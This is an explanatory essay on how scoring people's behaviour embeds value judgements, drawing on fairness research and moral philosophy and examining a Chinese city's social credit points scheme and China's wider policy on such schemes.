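# Who decides what counts as a better person when AI systems score behaviour

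## What it means to score a person, and where value judgements enter

A score is a number, rank, grade or label given to a person based on their conduct or traits. Lenders score borrowers, passengers score taxi drivers, and some public authorities score residents or benefit claimants. Social scoring means scoring people on their behaviour in general, with consequences for how others treat them. In *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation*, Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019) say such a system needs a way to identify individuals, a store of information about each, and automatic rewards or penalties that depend on the score. Some of the information comes from measurement (a payment, a location) and some from other people's ratings. The operators expect people to change their behaviour to raise their scores, so somebody must first decide which behaviour is better.

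Suppose a town scores its residents on the hours they volunteer and the bills they pay late. Over a year, Ana volunteers 40 hours and pays two bills late, while Ben does neither. If the town gives 1 point for every 10 hours and takes away 5 for every late bill, Ana scores 4 − 10 = −6 and Ben scores 0, so Ben ranks as the better resident. If the town instead gives 5 points for every 10 hours and keeps the same penalty, Ana scores 20 − 10 = +10 and ranks above Ben, although the facts about them are the same.

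If the town gives *w* points per 10 hours of volunteering, Ana's score is 4*w* − 10, which is higher than Ben's score of zero when *w* is above 2.5. The points set an exchange rate between volunteering and late bills. One late bill cancels 50 hours of volunteering on the first scale and 10 on the second, and Ana and Ben tie when it cancels 20. Whether Ana paid two bills late is a fact that the town can look up, and can get wrong, but how many hours of volunteering make up for a late bill is a value judgement that her records can't settle.

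### From a purpose to something countable

The exchange rate is only the most visible judgement in the scheme. Designers of a score have to choose a purpose, a target, a proxy, labels (if a machine will learn the score), criteria, weights, a threshold and a consequence. That is roughly the logical order, though real projects go back and forth between these choices.

The town's purpose might be to get more volunteers, or to get its bills paid, or to make its residents better people. Whether a points scheme brings in volunteers is a factual question, and a trial could answer it. Whether the town should be trying is a different matter. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, separate this question of legitimacy from the more familiar one about how a system treats different groups. A perfectly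 even-handed system may still be one that nobody ought to deploy. (A state that wants to make people better also runs into the dispute between state neutrality, the view that it should not favour one conception of the good life over others, and perfectionism, the view that it may promote good ways of living and discourage bad ones.)

Accurate predictions can still serve a bad purpose. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe how American universities predict the discount that would persuade each applicant to enrol. A university can then take a $20,000 scholarship, enough to cover one needy student's tuition at some schools, and split it among four wealthier students who will pay the rest of their fees. This makes financial sense for the university, but it has shifted support towards wealthier applicants at the expense of equally qualified poorer ones.

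The target is the quality that the designers want the score to capture or predict, such as "good resident" or "good employee". Passi and Barocas imagine an employer who wants personable sales staff, can't say how to measure that, and settles for the applicants with the highest predicted sales. Another employer might decide that a good employee is one who is rarely late. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) uses that case to show how a definition can disadvantage a group. If immigrants are on average poorer and live further from work, they will be late more often, and the definition will count against them however well they do the job. How often people arrive late, and why, are matters of fact, but the employer's view that punctuality makes a good employee is a value judgement.

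Value judgements tend to enter without much debate. Passi and Barocas drew on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team and found that the people involved kept renegotiating what the problem was, rarely with explicit ethical considerations in mind. *FairTargetSim* (2024) presents an interactive simulator meant to make the choice of target explicit. A user defines two targets from the same psychometric test data, and the program builds a model for each and shows how the two differ in fairness and performance.

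A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a target nobody can measure directly. Here the factual questions multiply, since a proxy can follow its target closely or loosely, and more closely for some people than for others. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, go through several that went wrong:

- COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess defendants, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. An arrest is not a crime: police arrest innocent people and miss guilty ones.
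- Several American health programmes looked for the patients with the greatest needs by predicting who would cost the most. Black patients with the same needs had generated lower costs, partly because they had less access to care, and in one such model only 18% of the patients selected were Black.
- Britain's Universal Credit system counted income over a rolling month, so two monthly wages of £1,000 that arrived within one window looked like a single month's income of £2,000.

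The British case is a plain error, and anyone who understands wages would want it fixed. The other two cases are also partly errors. But if two officials disagree about whether "need" means being ill now or standing to gain most from treatment, a better proxy won't settle their argument, because they want to measure different things. Jacobs and Wallach want people to conduct such disputes openly, as disputes about values. Once the dispute is buried in the mathematics, the people the system affects most can hardly follow it. In Ana's town, the late bills may be a proxy for unreliability, but they may equally reflect an employer who pays wages on the fifth of the month when the rent is due on the first.

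### Rules that people write and rules that machines learn

The town's points list is a hand-written rule. Officials chose the numbers, and any computer involved only does the arithmetic. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish this kind of automation from software that learns to copy informal human judgements, such as a program that grades essays after training on essays that teachers have graded. Machine learning can also start from outcomes, such as who repaid a loan, and find which facts about people predict those outcomes.

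In both uses of machine learning, the designers collect examples, each with a label, the recorded answer that the model is to reproduce. The label may record an event or the judgement of a labeller, a person whose job is to assign labels. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, point out that this process involves two algorithms. The "trainer" searches through possible rules for the one that does best on some stated measure, such as how little its answers differ from the labels. The "screener" is the resulting rule, which scores new people.

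Suppose the town drops its points list and pays labellers to compare pairs of residents. Nobody has to choose an exchange rate between volunteering and late bills, but there will still be one. If the labellers mostly prefer people like Ana to people like Ben, and the penalty for a late bill stays at 5 points, any simple points rule that reproduces their preference has to give more than 2.5 points per 10 hours of volunteering. The trainer will find such a number. The value judgement has moved from the points list into the labels, though the labellers may never have thought about hours per bill and the officials can truthfully report that they didn't choose the weight.

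Whether a labeller correctly noted what happened and how often two labellers agree are factual questions, but choosing whose judgement should count as the right answer requires a value judgement. Whoever words the question that the labellers answer can also change the verdict. Labelling errors are hard to catch because, as Passi and Barocas explain, a model learns its labels whether or not they are accurate, and developers usually test it on further examples labelled by the same process. A reported accuracy of 95% then means that the model agrees with the labels 95% of the time, so if the labellers all shared a prejudice, reproducing it raises the model's measured accuracy.

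### Criteria, weights, thresholds and consequences

Criteria are the things that count towards the score. Ben spends his evenings nursing his father, but the town has no criterion for that, so his score stays at zero, the same as that of a man who spends his evenings watching television. Facts limit what the town can record, but deciding what it ought to count, and what to leave out, is a value judgement.

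Adding a criterion for family care would also be complicated. Frank Pasquale, a legal scholar who wrote about China's social credit plans in Boston Review (2018), asks what it would take to score "filial piety", or devotion to parents and grandparents. Whoever designs the score would have to decide when a nagging father deserves a shorter visit, whether one of three children owes less time than an only child, and whether a rich daughter owes more than a poor one. Families answer such questions all the time without a general rule, but a scoring system requires quantified, standard answers, so, as Pasquale stresses, somebody has to define every misdeed and every merit.

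Weights set how much each criterion counts in the total relative to the others. Economists and statisticians who build national rankings have long worried about them. The 2008 *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, published jointly by the OECD and the European Commission, states that "weights are essentially value judgements", whatever method produces them. The handbook covers countries, but the same arithmetic applies to scoring people, including several traps for designers who hope to stay neutral.

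Weighting all criteria equally is still a choice of weights, since it implies that every criterion is worth the same. When criteria overlap, the same behaviour is counted twice. Suppose Ana's town, on its second and more generous scale, also takes off 5 points for every reminder letter. Each late bill triggers one letter, so Ana loses another 10 points for the same two bills and falls from +10 to 0, level with Ben. Adding points up also assumes that a surplus on one criterion can make up for a deficit on another. The town might reject that assumption and rule that nobody with a late bill may outrank anybody without one. Ana would then rank below Ben however many hours she volunteered. The handbook recommends methods that forbid such compensation where different goals are equally legitimate and important. Deciding whether they are is again a value judgement rather than a statistical exercise.

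A threshold is the score at which treatment changes. If everybody at zero or above swims free at the town pool, Ben swims free and Ana pays on the first scale, but both swim free on the second. The threshold also discards most of the information in the score, since a resident on −1 pays the same as a resident on −60. In a similar example from the handbook, a country 300% above the mean and another 25% above it are both classed only as "above average". The town can find out how many residents a threshold excludes, and how many of those it excludes because of a clerical error. It still has to decide whether wrongly charging Ana is worse than wrongly letting someone else in free.

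Scoring a person also means deciding what the score will affect. The same number can decide whether someone gets a free swim and whether they are refused a flat, though the flat matters far more. Pasquale's main objection to social scoring is that a general score can spread the penalty for one offence across the rest of a person's life. A court that finds a factory owner guilty of polluting a river punishes the pollution, but a general score can also affect his loans, his travel and his children's schools. Pasquale draws on the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that different goods should be distributed on different grounds, such as medical need for a kidney and votes for an office. Walzer called it tyranny when one currency takes over all of them. Money can do this, and Pasquale argues that points can too. Researchers can study how a penalty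 affects people's lives, but whether a late bill should affect a school place depends on what one thinks school places are for.

### Merit, desert and disputed words

Merit can differ from moral desert. This matters if someone in the town hall argues that the scheme isn't arbitrary because it rewards merit. Merit is whatever qualities or acts a scheme treats as grounds for reward, while moral desert is what a person ought to receive because of how good or bad their conduct or character is. If Ana volunteers only for the points, she has exactly as much merit under the scheme as a neighbour who volunteers out of kindness, but many people would say that she deserves less.

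The economist Amartya Sen argued in his essay "Merit and Justice" (2000) that merit has no content without a view of the good society. An act has merit if it contributes to something worth having, so people who disagree about what is worth having will disagree about merit even when they share all the facts. Someone who thinks great inequality is bad has reason to count reducing it as a merit. Sen also distinguished rewarding an act because the reward encourages good results from rewarding it because the act was right in itself. On the first view, Ana's points are an incentive that the town raises when volunteers are scarce, and it would be a mistake to read her −6 as a verdict on her character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023) cites Sen's complaint that the idea lacks clarity. It also cites the political philosopher David Miller's complaint that without a clear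 meaning we have no "proper measuring rod" for how meritocratic a society is.

The philosopher Thomas Mulligan is far more confident. In *Justice and the Meritocratic State* he argues that rewarding merit gives citizens their just deserts, and he cites empirical research showing that people across ideological and cultural lines want rewards to reflect merit. This broad support doesn't help much with Ana and Ben, because two people can both want the town to reward merit and still disagree about which of them has more of it. An employer can at least measure applicants against the requirements of a job, but a town that scores its residents has no such requirements to measure them against.

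Could careful people just argue until they agreed on one? W. B. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, thought that for some concepts they could not, and that this was no sign of stupidity or bad faith. He imagined a sport a little like skittles, in which the champions are whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, others for swerve or spin. Each team's supporters can give real reasons for thinking that theirs is the way to play, and nothing ranks the reasons. Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept follow from the picture:

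- It credits someone with an achievement.
- The achievement has several parts, and people can reasonably put the parts in different orders of importance.
- New circumstances can change what counts as achieving it, in ways that nobody can lay down in advance.
- Each side knows that others use the concept differently, and uses it partly against them.

His championship has no points system. He says one would be "difficult, if not impossible" to work under the championship's other conditions, because no general principle could decide whether the fast team had advanced the game more than the straight one. His list of contested terms includes "a good Christian", "a good patriot" and "a good husband". One speaker grants that the husband was faithful, sober and hard-working and never raised his hand or his voice, and then adds "BUT". A scoring scheme can take account of that reservation only if somebody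 makes it a separate criterion and gives it a weight.

One could object that the supporters are confused, and that fast bowling and straight bowling are two sports sharing one name. Gallie answered that the rivals must all trace their way of playing to a common model whose authority they accept. He also required that their competition plausibly keep that model's achievement alive. Democracy has such a model, he thought, in a long tradition of revolts against inequality. Whether "good citizen" has one is less clear, so it is safer to call it a contestable concept, meaning one whose correct application informed and reasonable people dispute. That claim is weaker than Gallie's, but it is enough to make scoring people difficult to justify. It also doesn't imply that every use of the concept is equally good. Gallie insisted that an argument can have real force even for people it fails to convert,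 and that rival uses have lasting value as criticism of one's own. A published set of weights picks one order of importance and excludes the others for as long as it is in use.

Designers still make value judgements when they score something more specific than goodness, such as whether a person is lazy, rude or trustworthy. Philosophers call these thick concepts because they describe and evaluate at once. The label comes from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), which characterised such concepts as both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". For example, a selfish act has to involve putting oneself ahead of others, and calling it selfish normally also gives a reason against doing it. Pekka Väyrynen's survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Thick Ethical Concepts* (2025), adds that many of these concepts have a point only within a particular outlook.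 Industriousness seems to be a virtue only against a background such as the Protestant work ethic.

Philosophers disagree about whether the description in a word like "rude" can be separated from the value judgement. R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn held that it can, at least in principle. On their view, "rude" combines a neutral description, such as causing offence by showing disrespect, with a separate expression of disapproval. Bernard Williams and Hilary Putnam held that the two cannot be separated. The best-known argument for this second view is John McDowell's. If a neutral description picked out the same cases as "rude", an outsider who did not understand why a community cared about rudeness could still learn to apply the word correctly to new cases. McDowell thought that no such outsider could, and concluded that no neutral description covers exactly the same cases as the word.

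This disagreement affects how a score can be built. If Hare was right, labellers could record the neutral part, and somebody else could decide openly how bad it is. If McDowell was right, no checklist of neutral features will keep matching "rude" as new cases come up, and a labeller who applies the word well is already evaluating. Väyrynen more cautiously takes the argument to count against a neutral description that matches the word in every case. The description and the evaluation might still be distinct, with the evaluation helping to determine which cases the word covers. Even then, the labeller would need to evaluate to do her job.

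### The case for writing it down

All of this also applies to decisions made without scores. A clerk who decides in his head whether Ana gets a flat has a purpose and some idea of a good tenant, and he weighs late bills against good works. Nobody can look up the weights he uses, and he may not know them himself. They may change during the day, and they may differ for people who look like Ana. The strongest argument for scoring is that people can inspect explicit criteria, and an institution can apply them to everyone in the same way.

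Kleinberg and colleagues make the argument with discrimination law in mind. People who discriminate can lie about it, and psychological research suggests that people often don't know their own reasons. An article from the Chicago Booth business school quotes them calling human cognition "the ultimate 'black box'". An algorithm may be impossible to understand by reading its code, but an investigator can see what data it learned from and what its makers set it to maximise, and can change one fact about an applicant and run it again. Ana can do this by hand for the town's first scale. One late bill instead of two would have left her on −1, still behind Ben, and none would have put her on +4.

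Scoring people by algorithm can bring large gains. In a study of decisions about whom to jail before trial in New York, an algorithm separated high-risk from low-risk defendants well enough that, in principle, the city could have jailed 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic defendants, who made up nine in ten of those in jail, stood to benefit most.

Kleinberg and colleagues think discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now unless somebody keeps an algorithm's training data and other components and makes them available for examination. They also think the weak point of any algorithm is the people who build it, who choose the outcome, the inputs and the examples. Their best cases involve an outcome that can be checked afterwards, such as whether a defendant commits a crime, but no later event will show whether Ana was a better resident than Ben.

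Applying one rule to everybody also doesn't guarantee consistent scores. Jacobs and Wallach recount the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience. Using the same formula, a model based on pupils' test results scored him at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Still, Clifford had two scores to compare, while most people have less to go on when a superior takes a dislike to them.

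How much that is worth depends on who can find and change the standard behind the number, so the same three questions apply to every scheme, from a town's points list to a trained model. The first is who set the standard, which may have been a legislature, a lender, an engineer, or labellers who never learned what their answers were for. The second is where they recorded it. A printed list of points is easy to find, while a standard that exists only in thousands of labels may take an expert to reconstruct. The third is whether only the people who run the scheme can change the standard, or whether a court, the voters or Ana can too.

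## A Chinese city that gives points for good and bad deeds

Ana's town has a real counterpart in northeast China, a city of about a million people with hundreds of rules instead of two. The sociologists Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas studied it in *Trusting by Numbers* (2024) under the pseudonym "Meritown". According to Stanford SCCEI's brief on the study, *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, their main source was the city's 2019 social credit regulation, which lists the rules and their points. They also read 45 other policy documents, observed life in three communities and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials between 2019 and 2022. To see which rules merely repeated existing law, they checked them against two databases of Chinese legislation.

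Under the 2019 rules, every adult started with 1,000 points and a grade of A, tied to their national identity number. Of the 389 rules, 124 added points and 265 took them away. There were eight grades, from AAA to D. Residents with the top grade got benefits such as discounted heating, while the police monitored those who fell to D.

A local government office runs the scheme, supervised jointly by the city's Communist Party secretary and its mayor. Traffic police and banks send it data, and it relies on staff of village and residential committees to report everyday conduct, such as how people dispose of their rubbish. Residents can appeal online against their scores. This helps someone wrongly reported for dumping rubbish, but it's less clear how it helps someone who did dump it and thinks the penalty is absurd.

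### What the officials chose to count

Liu and Rona-Tas sorted the rewards into five areas: donations, volunteering, government work, social honours and reporting problems. They sorted the penalties into political, economic, and moral or ethical offences, disorderly conduct, defying authority, and a leftover category called "unspecified punishment". About two thirds of the offences were already punishable under existing laws and regulations, so the city was adding a second penalty. The remaining third shows more of the officials' own view of a good resident, because existing law did not require them to punish those offences.

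Some of the values that the brief reports, including two from the pandemic, look like this:

| Conduct | Points |
|---|---|
| Taking part in disease control during the pandemic | +100 |
| 300 hours of volunteering | +50 |
| Not wearing a mask during the pandemic | −10 |
| Tutoring privately while employed as a public school teacher | −20 |
| Abusing a family member | −50 |
| Heading a company that goes bankrupt | −50 |

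Judged by these points, abusing a relative is as bad as going bankrupt and five times as bad as leaving your mask at home. Probably nobody in the city government compared the three. More likely, different officials added different rules at different times, each with a local problem in mind. The comparisons still affect residents' grades, even if nobody intended them.

For 71 severe offences, the city also lowered a resident's grade directly. A drunk-driving conviction, for example, took someone from AAA straight to B. Political offences made up a quarter of the 71, the largest share, while moral and ethical offences made up a tenth. According to the Stanford SCCEI brief, 67% of the political offences involved petitioning the local government, which means asking officials to act on a grievance. Petitioning is legal in China, though local officials often discourage it. The 67% seems to refer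 to the severe offences, since the brief gives it in its passage on them and a quarter of 71 is about 18 rules, of which 12 would be 67%. If so, about one severe offence in six concerned petitioning.

The city rewarded residents for reporting problems, so its officials evidently wanted to hear some complaints. But the officials who set the penalty for petitioning belong to the same government that receives the petitions. Appealing the accuracy of the record would not help someone who did petition. Economists have modelled scores that mix rewards for good deeds with rewards for obedience.

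The officials could also change the list quickly. They added rewards for volunteering when the city was promoting civic engagement, and new rules about masks and disease control during the pandemic. One can defend this, since a city in an epidemic has good reason to want people in masks, and a legislature may take months to act. But a resident who behaved the same way in 2019 and 2020 could get a different score each year, and it would be odd to say her trustworthiness had changed. Sen's idea of merit as an incentive describes these rules better than any idea of moral desert does.

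Public servants had more to gain and lose than other residents. They could lose points for playing cards at work or for a bad attitude towards clients, and they had to earn bonus points every year to stay eligible for promotion. Since 2020, volunteering has been the only way to earn those bonus points, so public servants who want to stay eligible have to volunteer.

### Whether 300 hours can cancel abuse

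Liu and Rona-Tas object that the city treats very different acts as equal, whereas a court would consider intent and context. In the brief's example, a person with 1,000 points loses 50 for abusing a family member and gets them back by volunteering for 300 hours.

It is uncertain how many points volunteering earns. The brief also mentions a reward of 2 points per 10 hours. At that rate, 300 hours would earn 60 points, and 250 would be enough to make up for the abuse. The city may award points in steps or cap the total. The brief doesn't explain the difference, but the moral problem is much the same at 250 hours as at 300.

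Adding up the points assumes that the +50 and the −50 are amounts of one thing, which the regulation calls credit. It also assumes that an hour of volunteering is worth the same whatever else the volunteer has done, and that the order of events doesn't matter. A man could therefore volunteer for 300 hours, then abuse his wife, and still have the 1,000 points he started with. The list's designers may not have intended this, but it follows from using a sum.

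Some philosophers think that certain goods and wrongs share no common scale, and call them incommensurable. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz used the word for two options when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good either. This is impossible with heights or prices, but it could happen with values. For example, a student might be unable to say whether nursing or music would be the better career for her. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary for nurses would settle the matter. It usually doesn't, which suggests that the two careers were not equally good.

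The same test applies to Meritown. Take two residents with 1,000 points each. One has done nothing on the list, and the other has abused a relative and volunteered for 300 hours. If they were equally good, another 10 hours of volunteering, worth 2 points, would make the second the better resident, which hardly anyone would accept.

Many people would say that the second man is simply worse, and would still say so if he had volunteered for 3,000 hours. They can rank the two men, so this doesn't yet show that the two records are incommensurable. They object to letting one criterion compensate for another, and a city can rule that out without giving up scores. Meritown had already done so for drunk drivers, who lost their AAA grade whatever their points total. The officials therefore knew how to stop volunteering from offsetting an offence, but in the brief's example they had not done this for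 family abuse.

Incommensurability matters more when neither record is plainly worse. Suppose one resident gives up her evenings to care for a sick parent, while another spends his getting a polluting workshop closed down. People may agree on all the facts and still not know how to rank the two. Ruth Chang, in "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), argues that such options can still be comparable. She calls them "on a par" and thinks people can choose between them for good reasons. Even if she's right, points can't represent parity, because either one total is higher or the two are equal, so the city has to invent a ranking or declare a tie.

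Chinese internet users had a version of this argument in 2019, when the National Health Commission announced a plan to bring blood donation into the social credit system. *Credit is a basket* analyses comments from the time on Weibo, a large social media site, where describing credit as a basket became a popular form of criticism. People disputed whether such different signs of trustworthiness were comparable, and whether a moral deed should bring a financial advantage. Raz would have understood the second complaint. He thought that refusing to put a price on a friendship is part of being a friend, so anyone willing to trade a friend for money has misunderstood the friendship. Someone could make the same argument about a gift of blood that improves the donor's chances of a loan.

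A defender of the list can answer that public bodies often compare unlike things. Courts award money for lost limbs, and judges sometimes give a lighter sentence to an offender who has done a lot for his neighbours. These examples show that such comparisons aren't always senseless, but they work less well as a defence of Meritown. Damages for a lost limb go to the person who lost it, whereas an abuser's volunteering benefits whoever needed a volunteer and does nothing for the relative he abused. A judge also weighs good character in a single case, knowing its facts, and doesn't announce in advance how many hours of volunteering will offset the next offence.

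### Penalties without blame

Another problem is that the bankruptcy rule doesn't account for why a company failed. The penalty in the brief is 50 points whether the company's head was reckless or its biggest customer stopped paying.

The legal scholar Chen (2024) argues in *Disregarding Blameworthiness, Prioritizing Deterrence* that the restrictions Chinese authorities impose on people they label untrustworthy amount to punishment and should meet the standards for it, although officials don't classify them as ordinary punishments. On a liberal view, the state may punish only people who are to blame for what they did, and the punishment must be proportionate to its aims of retribution and deterrence. Chen says these principles have generally guided China's own reforms of punitive powers since the 1980s, but many social credit penalties depart from them because the authorities disregard blame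 and put too much weight on deterrence, without being able to predict reliably who will do wrong.

Chen writes about the wider system rather than Meritown's points, but the argument applies to both. The bankruptcy rule may make some company heads more careful, and an official might add that investigating every failure would take years. But the rule also penalises people who were already careful and failed anyway, which a requirement of blame is meant to prevent. Chen also criticises data-driven evaluation for treating a statistical correlation as a moral reason. Bankrupt owners may, on average, be less reliable than solvent ones, but that doesn't show whether a particular owner did anything wrong.

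Chen doesn't think better legislation would fix this, because a law could give the restrictions a proper legal basis and still allow penalties without blame. Chen wants to discard the idea of a general "trustworthiness" detached from context, and to take seriously each person's capacity to understand and choose what they do. If Chen is right, Meritown's list would be objectionable even with fairer weights. *From Datafication to Data State*, an earlier article by Cheung and Chen, already listed the evaluation of individuals out of context among the system's inherent defects.

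### Who can earn the points

Even a resident who shares all the officials' values may find it hard to get a good score. Liu and Rona-Tas found that rural residents faced 28% of penalties but had only 6% of reward opportunities, while for urban residents the figures were 12% and 48%. It's unclear from the brief what these are percentages of, but 81% of the rewards and 67% of the penalties applied to everybody, so the rural and urban figures probably describe the rules aimed at particular groups. If so, the gap affects a minority of the rules, but it's large and favours urban residents in both penalties and rewards.

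*Moral Digital Governance on the Ground*, a study presented at a conference in August 2026, suggests that formally equal opportunities wouldn't be enough. It covers a scheme in "Longshan", another anonymised place in northern China, and draws on more than 2.3 million records of residents' participation from 2019 to 2023, 135 interviews and ten months of observation. The top scorers were *dama*, older women with plenty of free time and good connections to the people who ran the scheme. Middle-aged Party members with jobs came second because they had less time. Freelance or retired sanitation and maintenance workers also had time and took part repeatedly, but their scores stayed close to zero. The study attributes this mainly to their limited connections with the people running the scheme.

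That result is striking for a programme about public-spiritedness, because the workers had spent their careers cleaning and repairing the neighbourhood. It also weakens the case for explicit rules as a cure for favouritism. The people running the scheme in Longshan applied its indicators flexibly, even though the main measurable one, volunteer hours, seems easy to count. They also had a say in who could enter the city-level activities, which carried the high scores. So clerks still had some of the discretion that explicit criteria are supposed to control, because they could influence who got the chance to earn points.

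Liu's doctoral dissertation on Meritown, *Governing Everything*, raises doubts about the city's records. The city government can't observe most behaviour, so it depends on committees and other bodies with interests of their own. These bodies produced data only about selected groups and for selected purposes, often because more senior officials wanted evidence that governance was working. Liu compares the result to a zoo, a controlled environment that shouldn't be mistaken for the wild. A resident's high score may therefore reflect someone's need to report good residents as well as, or instead of, the resident's good behaviour.

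### How common such schemes are

China has no single score that follows every citizen through life, though newspaper stories have often described one. Of about 330 Chinese cities, 19 (roughly 6%) had a local scheme like Meritown's, which tracked the widest range of behaviour of them all. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a report from MERICS, a German research institute that specialises in China, says that an all-encompassing score was never part of the plan. Most of the effort went into digital files that record whether people and companies comply with the law.

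The heavier penalties come from blacklists, which don't use points. The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* estimates that at least ten million people are on one. About nine million of those entries are on the Supreme People's Court's list of people who have defied a court order. Depending on the list, a person may be unable to fly, take a high-speed train or get a loan. Some companies ended up on the court's list over a fine of only 500 yuan, and their executives could not board a plane or leave the country.

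The cities that did score residents used different standards, so a person with the same record could look better in one city than in another. Caixin Global's *Social Credit Scores as an 'Everything Bucket'* (2019) reported that Suzhou gave residents points for donating blood and volunteering and deducted them for loan defaults, crimes and traffic offences. The total, named the Osmanthus score after the city's flower, could make bank loans and public services easier or harder to get. One of the system's architects told The Nation that Rongcheng, a small city in Shandong province known for its scheme, concentrated on morality and civic-mindedness, whereas Hangzhou cared about its reputation for innovation.

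The central government had not clearly defined "social credit." When researchers asked local officials in 2019 what the social credit system was, they received the reply, "Is it possible that you scholars can tell me?" Caixin Global's editorial *China Urgently Needs Standardized Punishments for Credit Violations* (2019) complained that local governments had too much freedom to interpret social credit and were competing to write new penalties. On this account, a city's list reflected the views of good conduct held by the officials then in office, who had little guidance from the central government.

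### The case officials make, and what residents think

Chinese officials defend social credit in general. It began about twenty-five years ago as a response to counterfeit goods, chains of unpaid debts and widespread disregard for the law. *Trust is good, control is better*, a dissertation from Leiden University, describes the system as a response to a perceived moral crisis across Chinese society. More recently the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the main planning agency, has said that social credit has improved the business environment, helped companies to borrow and made government more efficient. The State Council published those claims in 2025 with its announcement of new guidelines. In the same notice, the NDRC admitted that the rules were inconsistent. The courts say the system has recovered billions from people who had ignored their judgments.

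Most of these results, if real, come from the blacklists and the company records. When a court recovers a debt by banning the debtor from flying, it shows that travel bans work on debtors, but this does not support a list that weighs volunteering against family abuse. To defend Meritown's list, officials must also argue that a city should reward good character, which is a philosophical claim about the proper role of the state.

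Some of the public accepts at least the first part of the argument. *Protecting society from itself* (Steinhardt and Göbel, 2026) examined more than 1,500 social media posts about the system and found that the state had some success in presenting deeper intrusion as protection for a society without norms. The posts may not reflect what people privately think, since people have reasons to be careful about what they write on Chinese social media.

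People in Rongcheng sounded mostly indifferent when asked in person. In the South China Morning Post's *The complex reality of China's social credit system*, one man said the scheme was for retirees with nothing much to do. Liu Huayang, who sells cooked meat, had received the highest integrity rating in his market's own scheme, but nothing happened afterwards. "My face is the best credit," he said. The newspaper also reported that high scorers in a nearby village got extra rice, cooking oil and cash, and that villagers lost points for littering or neglecting elderly parents.

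Public servants took it more seriously. Wang Shuhong, a senior employee at the city's hospital, said she drove more carefully because she would now lose points as well as money for a traffic offence. So the scheme may well change behaviour where a career depends on it, although hardly anyone disputes that careful driving is good. When German journalists visited Rongcheng in 2024, they found nobody cared about collecting points any more.

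### What the central government now allows

In 2019 the NDRC ordered cities to use points only for rewards, not penalties. Chinese lawyers had argued that "credit" should mean financial reliability or compliance with the law, and that it had little to do with eating on the subway. At the end of 2020, after some cities had blacklisted people for refusing to wear masks, the central government restricted blacklists to severe violations of the law and threatened to abolish local pilots that didn't comply. The China Story reports that most of the experiments then ended or faded away. Rongcheng made its scheme voluntary and narrowed the range of behaviour it covered.

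The current policy comes from guidelines that the General Offices of the CPC Central Committee and the State Council (2025) issued in March 2025. They were still in use in May 2026, when the Yuzhong District Development and Reform Commission (2026) in Chongqing sent the full text to its local departments and told them to follow it. Under the fourth of the 23 measures, places "with the conditions" may evaluate individuals' credit as a reference when deciding on incentives for trustworthy people. It strictly forbids them to include private information or information unrelated to credit. The twelfth measure requires a basis in law or regulation for any penalty that reduces people's rights or adds to their obligations.

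These rules would remove much of Meritown's 2019 list, including the deductions. But the guidelines accept local regulations as a legal basis for penalties, so a city or province with the power to pass them can still add its own penalties. The eighteenth measure also encourages credit schemes in villages and neighbourhoods, though with fewer indicators and simpler rules. Even a scheme that only gives rewards still sorts people. If good scorers get cheaper heating, everyone else pays more than they do, and officials still have to decide what counts as a good scorer.

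Much then depends on what counts as credit information. The NDRC's note on a new national catalogue (2025) lists 13 categories that public bodies may enter in credit records, including court judgments, performance of contracts, compliance with laws and honours for honesty. They can add anything else only if a law, a regulation or a central policy document authorises it. Neither volunteering nor petitioning has its own category. These rules limit what a mayor can add to a list and move the decision from city hall to Beijing, but they don't give residents much more say.

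The government published a draft national law in late 2022, but in January 2026 NPC Observer, a website that follows China's legislature, still listed it as not enacted. Recent activity has mostly concerned business. In April, Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) reported a plan for unified rules on evaluating companies, partly to help small firms get loans.

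### How much of this is artificial intelligence

Very little of Meritown's scheme needed AI. Officials wrote the rules, committee staff reported the rubbish, and a computer could add up the points. MERICS (2021) found that the wider system also relied heavily on human investigations, reports and decisions, which left room for personal and political influence. *Automating Governance and Data-Driven Scoring in China* classes some social credit functions as less technological kinds of automated government, which use ordinary bureaucratic data entry and some help from the messaging app Weixin.

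Software companies have since become more involved in this kind of scoring. For *Rating villagers' morality*, Wang, Sun and Li (2026) visited ten villages in Zhejiang province where residents use Xiangcun Ding, an app with technical support from Alibaba. They found that the app, which appears to calculate villagers' moral scores automatically, depends on supervision by local government working with Alibaba. It also draws legitimacy from the work points that villagers earned in Mao's time, so older residents will have found the idea familiar.

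In a study published in October 2026, Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University, considers where this could lead. He describes rating systems that turn people's online and offline activity into scores and use those scores to predict their behaviour, according to IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report. Lin thinks AI could help governments assess risks and find people who need support, and cites a platform in Anhui province that identifies low-income residents for welfare. He also warns of opacity, discrimination and mass surveillance. He points out that a rating can affect how people fare with hospitals, lenders and government programmes even when it does not appear to change their legal rights.

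Lin's account of scoring by data mining doesn't fit Meritown's written list, and he acknowledges that only a limited number of Chinese cities score residents' behaviour. His warning is best read as being about what would happen if officials replaced such lists with predictions. Meritown's regulation listed what it penalised, so a critic could count the rules on petitioning and object to them. But a model trained on past records to predict which residents were "risky" could lower the same petitioners' scores without containing any rule about petitions.

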